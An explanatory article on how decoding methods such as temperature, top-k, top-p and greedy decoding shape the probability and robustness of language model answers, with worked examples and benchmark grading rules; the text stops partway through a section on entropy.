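# Robustness of language model answers under sampling

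## How a language model chooses its words

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that computes probabilities for the next piece of a text. In most products, a random draw then determines which of the likely pieces appears. Unlike an entry in a printed encyclopaedia, the answer can therefore change when the same model is asked the same question again. A chatbot asked for the capital of Australia might reply Canberra one time and Sydney another, so a single reply does not show how reliably it answers correctly.

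How much a language model's replies vary depends on the model, the prompt (the exact text it receives) and the decoding method (the rule that turns the model's probabilities into text). An answer is robust when it appears with high probability under a stated decoding method.

### Tokens and their probabilities

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. A short, common word is usually one token, and a long or rare one may take several. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026).

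Given the text so far, the model computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores, the logits, can be any real numbers, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results sum to 1. Every token therefore has a probability above zero, even one that makes no sense in context. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. Aboulalaâ warns against describing this step as predicting the best next word, because the model assigns a probability to every token and the decoding method then picks one.

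The model computes a distribution, the decoding method picks a token, and the token is appended to the text. The model then computes a new distribution for the longer text, and the process repeats until the decoding method picks a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. One complete output made this way is a sample.

The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it. For a prompt x and an output of n tokens:

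$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid x) = P(w_1 \mid x)\,P(w_2 \mid x, w_1)\cdots P(w_n \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{n-1})$$

Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.60 as the first token, then gives a full stop 0.90, then gives the end token 0.95. The output "Canberra." has probability 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.51. Each probability depends on the tokens already in the text. If the model draws "Sydney" first, it computes the probabilities of all later tokens from a text that contains "Sydney", so an early draw can determine the rest of the answer.

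Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, picture this process as a tree. Each node is a partial text, each branch adds one token, and a finished output is a path from the root to an end. Many paths can give the same answer. For example, "Canberra.", "It's Canberra." and a paragraph on the city's founding all name the same capital. The probability that the model answers Canberra is the sum of the probabilities of all those paths, so it can be much larger than the probability of any one text.

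### Sampling and greedy decoding on one example

Suppose that, for the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?", the first-token probabilities are Canberra 0.60, Sydney 0.25, Melbourne 0.10 and one other token 0.05. These numbers are made up. The example is also simplified, since it has only four possible first tokens and the first token settles the answer. A real chatbot may well begin with "The capital of Australia is", so the same choice would come a few tokens later.

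The simplest decoding method samples a token from the model's probability distribution without changing it. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, divided into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities. A computer can do the same by generating a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.60, the token is Canberra; from there to 0.85, it is Sydney; from there to 0.95, it is Melbourne; and above that, it is the fourth token. All of the model's information about Australia is in the probabilities, and the random number adds none. If two people each ask once, the chance that one gets Canberra and the other does not is 2 × 0.60 × 0.40, or 0.48, so nearly half of such pairs would disagree about whether the model answers correctly.

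Greedy decoding throws no dart. At every step it takes the most probable token:

$$w_t = \arg\max_v P(v \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

In the example it returns Canberra every time, with probability 1, although the model's own probability for Canberra is still 0.60.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which does not always produce the most probable complete text. Suppose the first token is "Canberra" with probability 0.60 and "Sydney" with probability 0.25. After "Sydney", the text ends at once with probability 0.98, so the bare text "Sydney" has probability 0.25 × 0.98 = 0.245. After "Canberra", the text can continue in several ways, the most likely with probability 0.40, so no complete text that begins with "Canberra" can have a probability above 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. The most probable complete text is therefore "Sydney", the wrong city, even though greedy decoding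 starts with "Canberra" and 60 per cent of samples would name it.

### Temperature

Temperature is a setting, written T, that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. The decoding method divides every logit by T and applies softmax again:

$$P_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}} = \frac{P(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u P(u)^{1/T}}$$

The second form is easier to use in a worked example because it uses only the probabilities. At temperature 0.5, the exponent 1/T is 2, and squaring the probabilities gives 0.36, 0.0625, 0.01 and 0.0025. These sum to 0.435, so Canberra's share is 0.36 / 0.435, or about 0.83. At temperature 2, the exponent is one half, and taking square roots gives about 0.775, 0.5, 0.316 and 0.224. These sum to 1.814, so Canberra's share falls to about 0.43. At temperature 1, the exponent is 1 and the probabilities stay the same.

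Temperature does not change the tokens' ranking by probability. Canberra is 2.4 times as likely as Sydney at temperature 1, about 5.8 times at temperature 0.5 and about 1.5 times at temperature 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1 and sampling becomes greedy decoding, but every token remains possible at any temperature above zero. As T grows without limit, the probability of each of the four tokens approaches 0.25.

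### Top-k and top-p sampling

That leftover possibility is a problem in practice because a real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens, each with a small probability. Aboulalaâ takes 3 per cent as a typical total for these tokens, which form the tail of the distribution. Over 500 tokens, the chance of drawing from the tail at least once is then 1 − 0.97^500, which is practically 1, and every token after a bad draw depends on it. For a three-token answer, the chance is about 9 per cent. Truncation methods delete the tail before the draw.

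Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Writing $A_k$ for the set of those tokens:

$$P_k(v) = \frac{P(v)}{\sum_{u \in A_k} P(u)} \text{ for } v \in A_k, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

With k = 2, only Canberra and Sydney remain in the example, and Melbourne can no longer appear. The two remaining probabilities sum to 0.85, so Canberra's becomes 0.60 / 0.85, or about 0.71, and Sydney's becomes about 0.29.

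The method became popular through work on fiction. In *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) drew each word of a story from the 10 most likely candidates in a vocabulary of about 105,000 words, and also tuned a temperature. They had found that beam search, which extends several partial texts at once to look for a highly probable complete text, produced short, generic sentences. Fully random sampling let in very unlikely words, which a model handles poorly if it hasn't been trained on such mistakes.

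A fixed k fits some positions in a text better than others. After "The capital of France is" one token may hold almost all the probability, and a k of 10 keeps nine poor candidates. After "The story begins with" hundreds of tokens may be reasonable, and the same k throws most of them away. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed letting the shape of the distribution set the number. Their method, nucleus sampling or top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p:

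$$\sum_{v \in A_p} P(v) \ge p$$

Top-p then rescales within $A_p$ just as top-k does within $A_k$. To find the set, it goes down the list from the top and stops as soon as the running total reaches p. With p = 0.8, Canberra alone has 0.60, and adding Sydney brings the total to 0.85, so the set contains both. This is the same set as for k = 2, so Canberra again gets about 0.71. The two methods agree here only because of these particular numbers; if Canberra had started at 0.90, top-p would have kept it alone, while top-k with k = 2 would still have kept a runner-up.

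Holtzman and colleagues also wanted to improve long texts. They showed that, from the same opening, OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over under beam search and drifted into nonsense under unrestricted sampling. Neither failure has much to do with one-word factual answers, but the sampling rules came to be used well beyond storytelling, and they affect answers to factual questions even when nobody chose them for that purpose.

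The table gives the example's first-token probabilities under each method. Top-k and top-p apply at temperature 1.

| Decoding method | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Other token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Top-k with k = 2, or top-p with p = 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
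| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Newer truncation rules include min-p, which keeps every token with at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability. *p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) introduced another, which computes its cutoff from the whole distribution and has no setting to tune. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (2026) points out that most of these rules keep a top portion of the list sorted by probability, so they differ only in where they cut. In the Canberra example at temperature 1, Canberra therefore has probability 1, 0.71, 0.63 or 0.60, depending on whether the rule keeps one, two, three or four tokens.

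### Combined settings

Temperature and truncation are often used together, and their order can matter. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) explains that temperature doesn't change the ranking of tokens, so top-k keeps the same set at every temperature, whereas top-p adds up probabilities, so it can keep a different set once temperature has changed them.

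Aboulalaâ gives the conventional order as temperature, then top-k, then top-p. Xiao and Zhu's formula instead chooses the set from the original probabilities and then applies temperature within it. With temperature 2 and p = 0.8, the first order flattens the distribution until Canberra and Sydney together reach only 0.70, so Melbourne joins the set and Canberra's final probability is about 0.49. Under the second order, the set is Canberra and Sydney, and Canberra's final probability is about 0.61. Two programs that display identical settings can therefore differ by 12 percentage points in the probability of answering Canberra. At temperature 0.5 under the conventional order, Canberra's probability of 0.83 already exceeds p, so it is the only token left and a nominally random method returns it every time.

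### Who sets the decoding method

*Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models* (Noarov, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) describes top-k and top-p as defaults or options in many popular models, including the GPT series, Gemini and Claude. The options for outside developers have been shrinking, however. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 returned an error if a request set temperature, top-p or top-k to anything other than the default. For later models, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave all three settings out of their requests.

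Google moved in the same direction gradually. The *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended keeping temperature at its default of 1.0 and warned that lower values could cause looping or worse performance. By July 2026, the software developer Schmalbach reported, Gemini 3.6 Flash was ignoring all three settings, so a program could keep sending a temperature of 0.2 with no effect. OpenAI's GPT-5 accepts only a temperature of 1, according to an error message that a developer posted in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*.

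Answers can still vary when the settings are fixed in this way. At temperature 1, the model still picks each word at random according to its probabilities, and the developer can't adjust those probabilities by changing the settings. But anyone running a model with downloadable weights can use any decoding method, including greedy decoding.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and on Claude Fable 5.2 this cannot be switched off. The reasoning also consists of tokens, so it varies from sample to sample when the decoding method is random. The probability that the model then answers Canberra depends on that reasoning. If half of the reasoning texts lead to a probability of 0.90 and the other half to 0.30, the overall probability of Canberra is 0.60, as in the simple example, but the next-token probability in any single run is either 0.90 or 0.30.

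## What it means for an answer to be robust

A model that reasons before it answers can reach "Canberra" through many chains of reasoning, and the answer's robustness depends on their total probability.

### The definition

Let M be the model, x the prompt and D the decoding method. An output property F is anything that is true or false of a finished output, such as "states that the capital is Canberra". Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that have it:

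$$P_{M,x,D}(F) = \sum_{y \text{ has } F} P_{M,D}(y \mid x)$$

Here $P_{M,D}(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the complete output y after the decoding method has sharpened, flattened or truncated the model's next-token probabilities. F is robust if the sum reaches a stated threshold, written τ (the Greek letter tau):

$$P_{M,x,D}(F) \ge \tau$$

Nobody can list every output of a real model, so in practice researchers draw samples and count how many have F.

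A claim of robustness is incomplete without the model, prompt, decoding method, property and threshold, because changing any one of them can change whether the answer is robust. In the made-up example about Australia's capital, with a threshold of 0.8, the answer Canberra is robust at temperature 0.5, where its probability is 0.83, but not at temperature 1, where it is 0.60. Top-k sampling with k = 2 gives it a probability of 0.71, so it is robust at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.8. If the fourth token in the example isn't the name of a city, the property "names an Australian city" has probability 0.95 at temperature 1, so it is robust even though no single city is.

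The prompt includes everything the model receives: the user's question, earlier messages in the conversation and any developer instructions the user can't see. An added instruction to answer only when certain could turn many correct answers into refusals. The claim also has to be about an exact version of the model, since a company can replace the model behind a chatbot without renaming the chatbot. If the model writes out its reasoning, the definition of F should make clear whether F applies only to the final answer, because the model may mention Sydney in its reasoning before rejecting it.

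When the threshold is above 0.5, two answers that exclude each other can't both be robust, since their probabilities would sum to more than 1. Often neither is robust. For example, at temperature 1, "answers Canberra" has probability 0.60 and "does not answer Canberra" has 0.40, both below the threshold of 0.8. So an answer can fail to be robust without the model reliably avoiding it. Greedy decoding rules out such cases. It produces only one output, so every property has probability 0 or 1, provided the computation gives exactly the same numbers every time.

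A robust answer does not have to be true. If a model nearly always gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, that wrong answer would be robust.

### Published versions

Researchers have published several measures of this kind, which differ in what they count and where they set the threshold. The closest to the sum above is the "output property probability" that Alpay and Alakkad (2026) define in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*. They describe what a prompt commits a model to as a collection of possible situations, each with a probability, and decoding as a rule that gives every output a probability in each situation. Their measure adds up the probabilities of the outputs with the property in each situation, then averages the totals over the situations. With only one situation, it equals the sum above.

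Alpay and Alakkad also define a threshold, but they apply it to a different quantity, the probability that a statement holds across the situations. They distinguish the two quantities because a prompt can determine what the answer is while random decoding still sometimes produces something else.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, work from samples alone. They asked which facts a model has stored and which it can state when questioned. For each question they drew eight replies at temperature 1, and a language model graded every reply against a reference answer. With c replies graded correct and i graded incorrect, the grade for the question is

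$$g = \frac{c}{c+i}$$

A question passes only if a majority of its sampled answers are right (g > 0.5), so four out of eight is not enough. A fact counts as known only if four separate questions about it all pass, so the claim covers several prompts rather than one.

The same work also uses "robustness" in a stricter sense, to mean consistent correctness across samples. If k of n replies are correct, Calderon and colleagues take k/n as the model's probability of being right. They then calculate the chance that at least a fraction p of the replies in a fresh run of n would be correct. The question passes at level p if that chance exceeds one half. Suppose six of eight replies are correct. The chance that a fresh run would contain at least six correct replies is 0.68, so the question passes at p = 0.75. The chance of at least seven is 0.37, so the question fails at p = 0.875. Here p serves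 as the threshold τ, and the researcher can set it to any value.

In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) use a much stricter standard, which they call 0.99-consistency. They asked language models each multiple-choice question ten times, using top-k sampling at three temperatures. A model is consistent on a question if it gives the same choice in at least nine of the ten runs. That choice doesn't have to be correct, so consistency can be measured without knowing the right answer. At temperature 0.3, Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct was consistent on 79 per cent of the questions in a general-knowledge test, but only 73 per cent of those consistent answers were right.

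Giving the same choice in at least nine of ten runs is weak evidence that a model's probability of giving it is as high as 0.99. Pinhanez and colleagues derived the 0.99 figure by asking how high that probability must be for a model to pass this test almost every time. A model that gives the choice with probability 0.99 passes 99.6 per cent of the time, but one at 0.90 passes 74 per cent of the time, and one at 0.80 passes 38 per cent.

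### One fact in many wordings

F covers a set of outputs because any single text is usually improbable, even when the answer it gives is nearly certain. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and can answer in fifty wordings, each with probability 0.019 and all naming Canberra. Each wording falls far below any sensible threshold, but the probability that the model answers Canberra is 0.95.

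The difference grows with length. A paragraph of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. Most of that improbability comes from harmless choices, such as whether to write "is located in" or "lies in". *Express Your Doubts* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, where "Heads" and "The coin landed on Heads" report the same event, but the probability of each text partly reflects how people tend to phrase such reports.

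Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) faced the same problem in *Are language models rational?* when they tried to define how strongly a language model believes something. They started with the probability that the model replies "yes" when asked whether a statement is the case. That figure is too low, because the model may also reply "yeah", "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more", so they add up the probabilities of all the replies that express assent. This is the same sum as in the definition of robustness, with "assents to the statement" as the property F, though whether it measures belief is a separate question.

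Someone still has to decide which replies belong to the set. Hofweber and colleagues don't give a full list of assenting replies, and they accept that making one involves debatable choices. They suggest that counting only "yes" and "no" may be close enough in practice for a yes-or-no question, but this shortcut isn't available for open questions.

### Sorting replies by meaning

Multiple-choice questions avoid the difficulty because the answer is a single letter, which is why Pinhanez and colleagues used them. For free text, researchers usually have another language model do the sorting. This grader receives the question, the reference answer, the reply to be judged and a page or more of rules with worked examples, and it returns a label such as "correct" or "incorrect". (Semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty, does without a reference answer and groups samples that mean the same thing.)

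Under Calderon and colleagues' rules, a reply is correct if it contains the important information in the reference answer and contradicts neither that answer nor the question. Differences in spelling, abbreviations and alternative names don't matter, so "Amendment XVII" matches "Seventeenth Amendment to the United States Constitution". The reply must also give the information as its answer to the question, not just mention it. One of their examples asks which Serbian guerrillas supported the Toplica Uprising, and the reference answer is "Chetniks". A reply that names the Komitadjis, "who were the enemies of the Chetnik bands", is wrong even though it mentions the Chetniks.

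A program that only searches for the right name would accept that reply, because it can't tell whether a reply mentions the name or gives it as the answer. The table shows how much this can matter for an invented set of 100 samples. The last column applies the rules of *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a test of 1,000 short factual questions. Its grader labels each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted.

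| Reply | Samples | Contains "Canberra" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital is Canberra." | 70 | Yes | Correct |
| "Probably Canberra, but I'm not sure." | 10 | Yes | Correct |
| "Either Canberra or Sydney." | 8 | Yes | Not attempted |
| "It isn't Canberra, as many people think. It's Sydney." | 5 | Yes | Incorrect |
| "I can't answer that." | 7 | No | Not attempted |

The word "Canberra" appears in 93 per cent of the samples, but the grader's rules accept 80 per cent as answering "Canberra". With a threshold of 90 per cent, mentioning Canberra is therefore robust, but answering "Canberra" is not.

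The eight replies that offer two cities are the hardest to grade. Haas and colleagues accept a list of candidates only if the reply eventually commits to the right one. Without this rule, a model could improve its score by listing several guesses. They had found the earlier rules too loose on this point. The grader in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the original SimpleQA test, allowed hedging and guessing as long as the reply fully included the reference answer and contained nothing incorrect. It is unclear whether "either Canberra or Sydney" contains anything incorrect. A grader prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) is looser still and counts a reply as correct if it matches, implies or "covers" the right answer. If a list of two cities counts as covering Canberra, the rate in the table rises from 80 to 88 per cent.

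Researchers also disagree about how to treat hedged replies. Haas and colleagues ignore the uncertainty and grade the answer the reply settles on, so "probably Canberra" is correct and "probably Sydney" is incorrect. Hofweber and colleagues would leave both out of their lists of assenting and dissenting replies. They want to check whether a model's expressions of confidence fit the strength of its belief, and the check would be circular if those expressions had already helped to determine the strength. Leaving out the hedged replies lowers the table's rate to 70 per cent. Counting them makes sense for measuring how often the right city reaches the user, but not for measuring how often the model states it flatly.

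A refusal can be hard to grade when it comes with an explanation. When asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department, one model replied that the series never gives the exact number, though it was clearly a long time. The reference answer was seven. Haas and colleagues found that the original grader was inconsistent on replies like this one, which can be read as a refusal or as a false claim about the series. Their revised prompt adds examples of such evasions so that the grader consistently labels them as not attempted. For a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, "I cannot find any information" is also labeled as not attempted, but the flat denial "Barack Obama does not have any children" is labeled as incorrect.

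A reply can also be right at the wrong level of detail. Calderon and colleagues have a separate label, "partially", for replies such as "photographer" where the reference answer is "documentary photographer". Haas and colleagues judge the necessary detail by the question, so "San Francisco" is enough for a question about the city where OpenAI has its headquarters, even if the reference answer adds California.

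For numerical answers, the level of detail is set by a tolerance. The original SimpleQA rules required agreement to the last significant figure of the reference answer, so the grader rejected a reply that 2,111,532 people had visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018 because the reference figure was 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues still required an exact match for small counts, but they gave roughly half of the numerical answers an acceptable range of about 5 per cent either way for very large quantities and about 1 per cent for medium-sized ones. On the same 1,073 questions, this change raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4. The tolerance can matter far more for a single question. If a model's estimates all fall within 2 per cent of the true figure but almost never match it exactly, the probability that it gives the exact number is near 0, while the probability that it gives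 the number to within 5 per cent is 1.

### Errors by the grader

Even with good rules, the grader makes mistakes, and these limit how high a rate anyone can measure. Let p be the true probability of a correct reply, a the share of correct replies that the grader wrongly rejects, and b the share of other replies that it wrongly accepts. The expected measured rate is

$$m = (1-a)\,p + b\,(1-p)$$

If the grader wrongly rejects 2 per cent of correct replies and never accepts a wrong one, a model that is right every time scores 98 per cent. No model could then reach a threshold of 0.99, except by luck in a small sample. Wrongly accepted replies do little to offset the wrong rejections when the model is nearly always right, because there are few wrong replies to accept. With p = 0.99 and both error rates at 2 per cent, the measured rate is 97 per cent.

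The formula also assumes that every correct reply is equally likely to be rejected, but real graders reject some correct replies more often than others. Calderon and colleagues asked models who developed the circuit for a type of voltage generator in 1919. One model correctly replied that Heinrich Greinacher had essentially discovered it. A grader running on Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the reply, but one running on GPT-5 rejected it, probably because the reply said "discovered" instead of "developed". If a model always answered in those words and the grader always rejected them, the model's measured rate on that question would be 0, even if the grader made no mistakes on other questions. A grader with an average error rate of 2 per cent can therefore still produce completely wrong results on a few questions. Reading a handful of the rejected replies is an easy way to find those questions.

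The two graders gave the same label to 98.2 per cent of 4,160 replies. Most disagreements arose where the Gemini grader had chosen "partially" or "other", the labels that Calderon and colleagues leave out of their grades. When they examined the disagreements by hand, they usually agreed with Gemini's label. High agreement is reassuring about the choice of grader, but it does not measure accuracy, because both graders followed the same rules and could make the same mistake on the same reply. The researchers had also refined those rules by studying errors made with Gemini.

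A grader is itself a language model, so its label can change from one run to the next. When the label is random, whether a reply has the property F is no longer a fixed yes or no. Greedy decoding makes the label repeatable, but not necessarily right. Haas and colleagues had the original grader judge each reply ten times at the very high temperature of 2, read the replies whose labels varied most, and based their new rules on the patterns they found.

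### Refusals and the choice of denominator

Suppose a model gives two correct answers and six refusals in eight samples. Among the replies that attempt an answer it is right 100 per cent of the time, and among all its replies it is right 25 per cent of the time. The first rate is conditional on an attempt. Writing A for "attempts an answer":

$$P(F \mid A) = \frac{P(F)}{P(A)}$$

The conditional rate (correct replies divided by attempts) is never lower than the unconditional rate (correct replies divided by all samples), because every correct reply is also an attempt. The fewer attempts a model makes, the further apart the two rates can be. In the table of 100 samples, 80 correct replies out of 85 attempts give a conditional rate of 94 per cent, which is above a threshold of 90 per cent, while the unconditional rate of 80 per cent is below it.

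The grade g that Calderon and colleagues use leaves out replies labelled "partially" or "other". In their example, three correct replies, one incorrect, two partial and two other give a grade of 0.75, although only 37.5 per cent of the eight replies were correct. They argue that any weight assigned to the omitted replies would be subjective. The choice made little difference in their experiments, where fewer than 5 per cent of replies fell into the two omitted groups and alternative treatments gave very similar results. They instructed the models to respond only with the answer, which leaves little room for refusals.

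The choice between scoring only attempted questions and scoring all questions matters a great deal for a model that often declines. Haas and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, which attempted only 35.5 per cent of their questions. It was right on 54.1 per cent of its attempts and 19.2 per cent of all the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9 per cent and was right on 55.9 per cent of its attempts and 55.3 per cent of all the questions. The two models were almost equally accurate when they answered, but a user of Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly three times as likely to receive a correct answer. These figures are averages over many questions, but the same arithmetic applies to the probability of one answer to a single question.

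Hofweber and colleagues also use a conditional rate, the probability of assent divided by the combined probability of assent and dissent. Suppose a model replies "yes" to a prompt with probability 0.50, assents in other words with probability 0.20, dissents with probability 0.10 and evades the question with probability 0.20. The same model and prompt then give 0.50 for "yes", 0.70 for assent in any words, and 0.70 / 0.80, or 0.875, for the conditional rate. A conditional rate suits their purpose because an evasive reply reveals little about whether the model would assent or dissent if it gave a definite answer.

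The unconditional rate is the relevant one for somebody who will ask once and use the reply, since a refusal leaves that person without an answer. If the worry is false information rather than missing information, "does not give a wrong answer" is a more suitable unconditional property. The model with two correct answers and six refusals has that property in all eight samples.

### Many robust statements together

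Suppose a model writes a short biography, and twenty particular statements each appear in 98 per cent of samples. Each statement is robust at a threshold of 0.95. If they appear independently of one another, the probability that all twenty appear in the same sample is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

so about a third of the biographies lack at least one of them. For all twenty to appear together 98 per cent of the time, each would need a probability of about 0.999. Alpay and Alakkad prove the general version for an answer with k parts, each correct independently with probability s: the whole answer is correct with probability $s^k$. A test that gives credit for each part therefore reports a rate of s, and a test that demands a perfect answer reports a much lower one for the same model.

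Statements in one sample are seldom independent, because every token depends on the ones before it. Without independence, the individual probabilities only set limits on the joint one. If $p_i$ is the probability of statement i, then

$$1 - \sum_i (1-p_i) \;\le\; P(\text{all}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

For the biography, the limits are 0.60 and 0.98. The upper limit applies if the statements always fail together, for example because the model refuses to write anything in 2 per cent of samples and otherwise includes all twenty. The lower limit applies if they never fail together, so that each statement is missing from a different 2 per cent of the samples. One can't tell which case holds from the rates for the separate statements, so one has to count the samples that contain all twenty.

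If a property is robust, any weaker property it implies is also robust. For example, if every output that names Canberra also names a city, then "names a city" is at least as probable as "names Canberra". But several robust properties can be less likely to hold together than any one of them alone, unless each has a probability of exactly 1. Alpay and Alakkad prove that statements with probability 1 can be combined without this loss, and that whatever follows from them also has probability 1.

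Philosophers have known about the problem since Henry Kyburg presented the lottery paradox in 1959. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. If it is rational to accept any statement with a probability above 0.99, it is rational to accept that ticket 1 will lose, which has a probability of 0.999. The same is true of every other ticket. Anyone who accepts all these statements and combines them must accept that no ticket will win, while knowing that one will.

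Similarly, suppose a language model is asked for a whole number from 1 to 1,000 and, unrealistically, picks each number equally often. "Does not pick 437" is then robust at a threshold of 0.99, and so is the same property for every other number. But each sample contains a number, so the probability that all 1,000 properties hold together is 0. This is a paradox in Kyburg's lottery because accepting two statements seems to commit a person to accepting both at once. Calling two properties robust doesn't commit anyone to accepting both at once, because it only describes how often each occurs. A contradiction would arise only if somebody treated each robust property as certain.

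The preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, is closer to what happens when a model writes at length. An author has checked every statement in a book and has good reason to believe each one. The author also knows from experience that books of this kind contain mistakes, and says so in the preface. Each belief is reasonable, but they can't all be true. Suppose a model writes a document with 500 statements, each independently correct with probability 0.99. The probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 0.993. At a threshold of 0.99, the correctness of each statement is robust, and so is the presence of at least one error in the document.

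## How the decoding method changes the result

### What a greedy answer leaves out

People who want repeatable answers from a language model usually choose greedy decoding, which should return the same text every time. However, this repetition doesn't show how probable the answer was. Suppose one model gives the year 1947 a probability of 0.99, and another gives it 0.35, with 0.33 for 1948 and 0.32 for 1949. Under greedy decoding, both models answer 1947 all 100 times in 100 runs. At temperature 1, the first would answer 1947 about 99 times and the second about 35 times. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token even when its probability is low, so it would choose a token with a probability of 0.10 over ten others at 0.09 each.

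Greedy decoding can also return an answer that differs from most sampled answers. Suppose a model solves a puzzle by first picking method A or method B, then stating a result of either 12 or 15.

| Path | Probability of the method | Probability of the result after that method | Probability of the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, then 12 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.330 |
| Method A, then 15 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.220 |
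| Method B, then 15 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.405 |
| Method B, then 12 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.045 |

Greedy decoding chooses method A and then the answer 12. The most probable complete text uses method B and gives the answer 15. Summed over both methods, 15 has a probability of 0.625 and 12 has a probability of 0.375, so greedy decoding always returns 12, the less probable answer.

Greedy and sampled results can differ a lot. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested coding agents, which are language models that edit software and run commands over many steps. Each agent tried to fix the same 500 real software issues ten times per setting. The model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 per cent of the issues at temperature 1 and 20.4 per cent at temperature 0 (greedy decoding). With a different set of tools around the same model, the figures were 34.4 and 19.2 per cent. For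 Mistral's Devstral-2, the difference was within the noise: 63.5 per cent at temperature 0.2 and 63.8 per cent at temperature 0. Greedy runs alone could not have shown that DeepSWE-preview would do much better with sampling and Devstral-2 would not.

### Truncation

Top-k and top-p sampling can make an answer robust by removing the alternatives. Suppose a model gives 1947 a probability of 0.91 and 1948 a probability of 0.05. At temperature 1 without truncation, 1947 is not robust at a threshold of 0.95. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps only 1947, because 0.91 exceeds p, and its probability becomes 1.

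If the right year is 1948, truncation makes the correct answer impossible to sample, even though it would appear about fifty times in a thousand untruncated samples. Anyone who saw only the truncated samples might conclude that the model had not learned the correct date at all.

Top-p can raise a token's probability by a factor of at most 1/p in one step, because the tokens it keeps have a total probability of at least p and rescaling divides each probability by that total. With p = 0.9 the limit is 1.11, so a one-token answer must have a probability of at least 0.855 before rescaling to reach a threshold of 0.95. The factors multiply from token to token, so over ten tokens they can raise the probability of a particular text by a factor of up to 2.9. Top-k has no such fixed limit, because the k tokens it keeps may hold only a small part of the total probability.

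When an answer can be reached by several paths, truncation can change which answer is the most probable. In the puzzle, top-p with p = 0.6 keeps both methods, because method A alone has a probability of only 0.55. It then keeps only 12 after method A and only 15 after method B. The probability of 15 falls from 0.625 to 0.45, so 12 becomes the more likely answer. With p = 0.5, only method A survives the first step and only 12 survives the second, so 15, the answer in most untruncated samples, never appears. Higher values of p remove less at each step, but long reasoning has many steps at which truncation can remove a path.

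### Raising the temperature until an answer breaks

Raising the temperature doesn't remove any possible tokens, so a researcher can raise it gradually and see when the model stops answering correctly. Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) did this in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* with five models: two from Meta's LLaMA family, two from Alibaba's Qwen family, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The questions came from three public collections: SQuAD, based mostly on Wikipedia; TriviaQA; and HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. The models had no documents to consult. Each prompt included two examples of short answers, and replies were limited to five tokens.

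For each model and each collection, the researchers found 1,000 questions that the model answered at temperature 0 in exactly the words of the reference answer. They then asked each question ten times at every temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, in steps of 0.2, now counting a reply as correct if it contained the reference answer. They defined a question's breaking temperature, $t_b$, as the lowest temperature at which fewer than half of its ten replies were correct.

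Accuracy fell with rising temperature for every model on every collection. The LLaMA models fell fastest and in some cases lost more than 60 per cent of their accuracy. Some answers stayed correct even at a temperature of 2.0.

Fastowski and colleagues combined the breaking temperature with entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the candidate tokens. They calculated it over the ten most probable tokens at each position of the original answer and averaged over the positions:

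$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(x_i)\log_{10} P(x_i)$$

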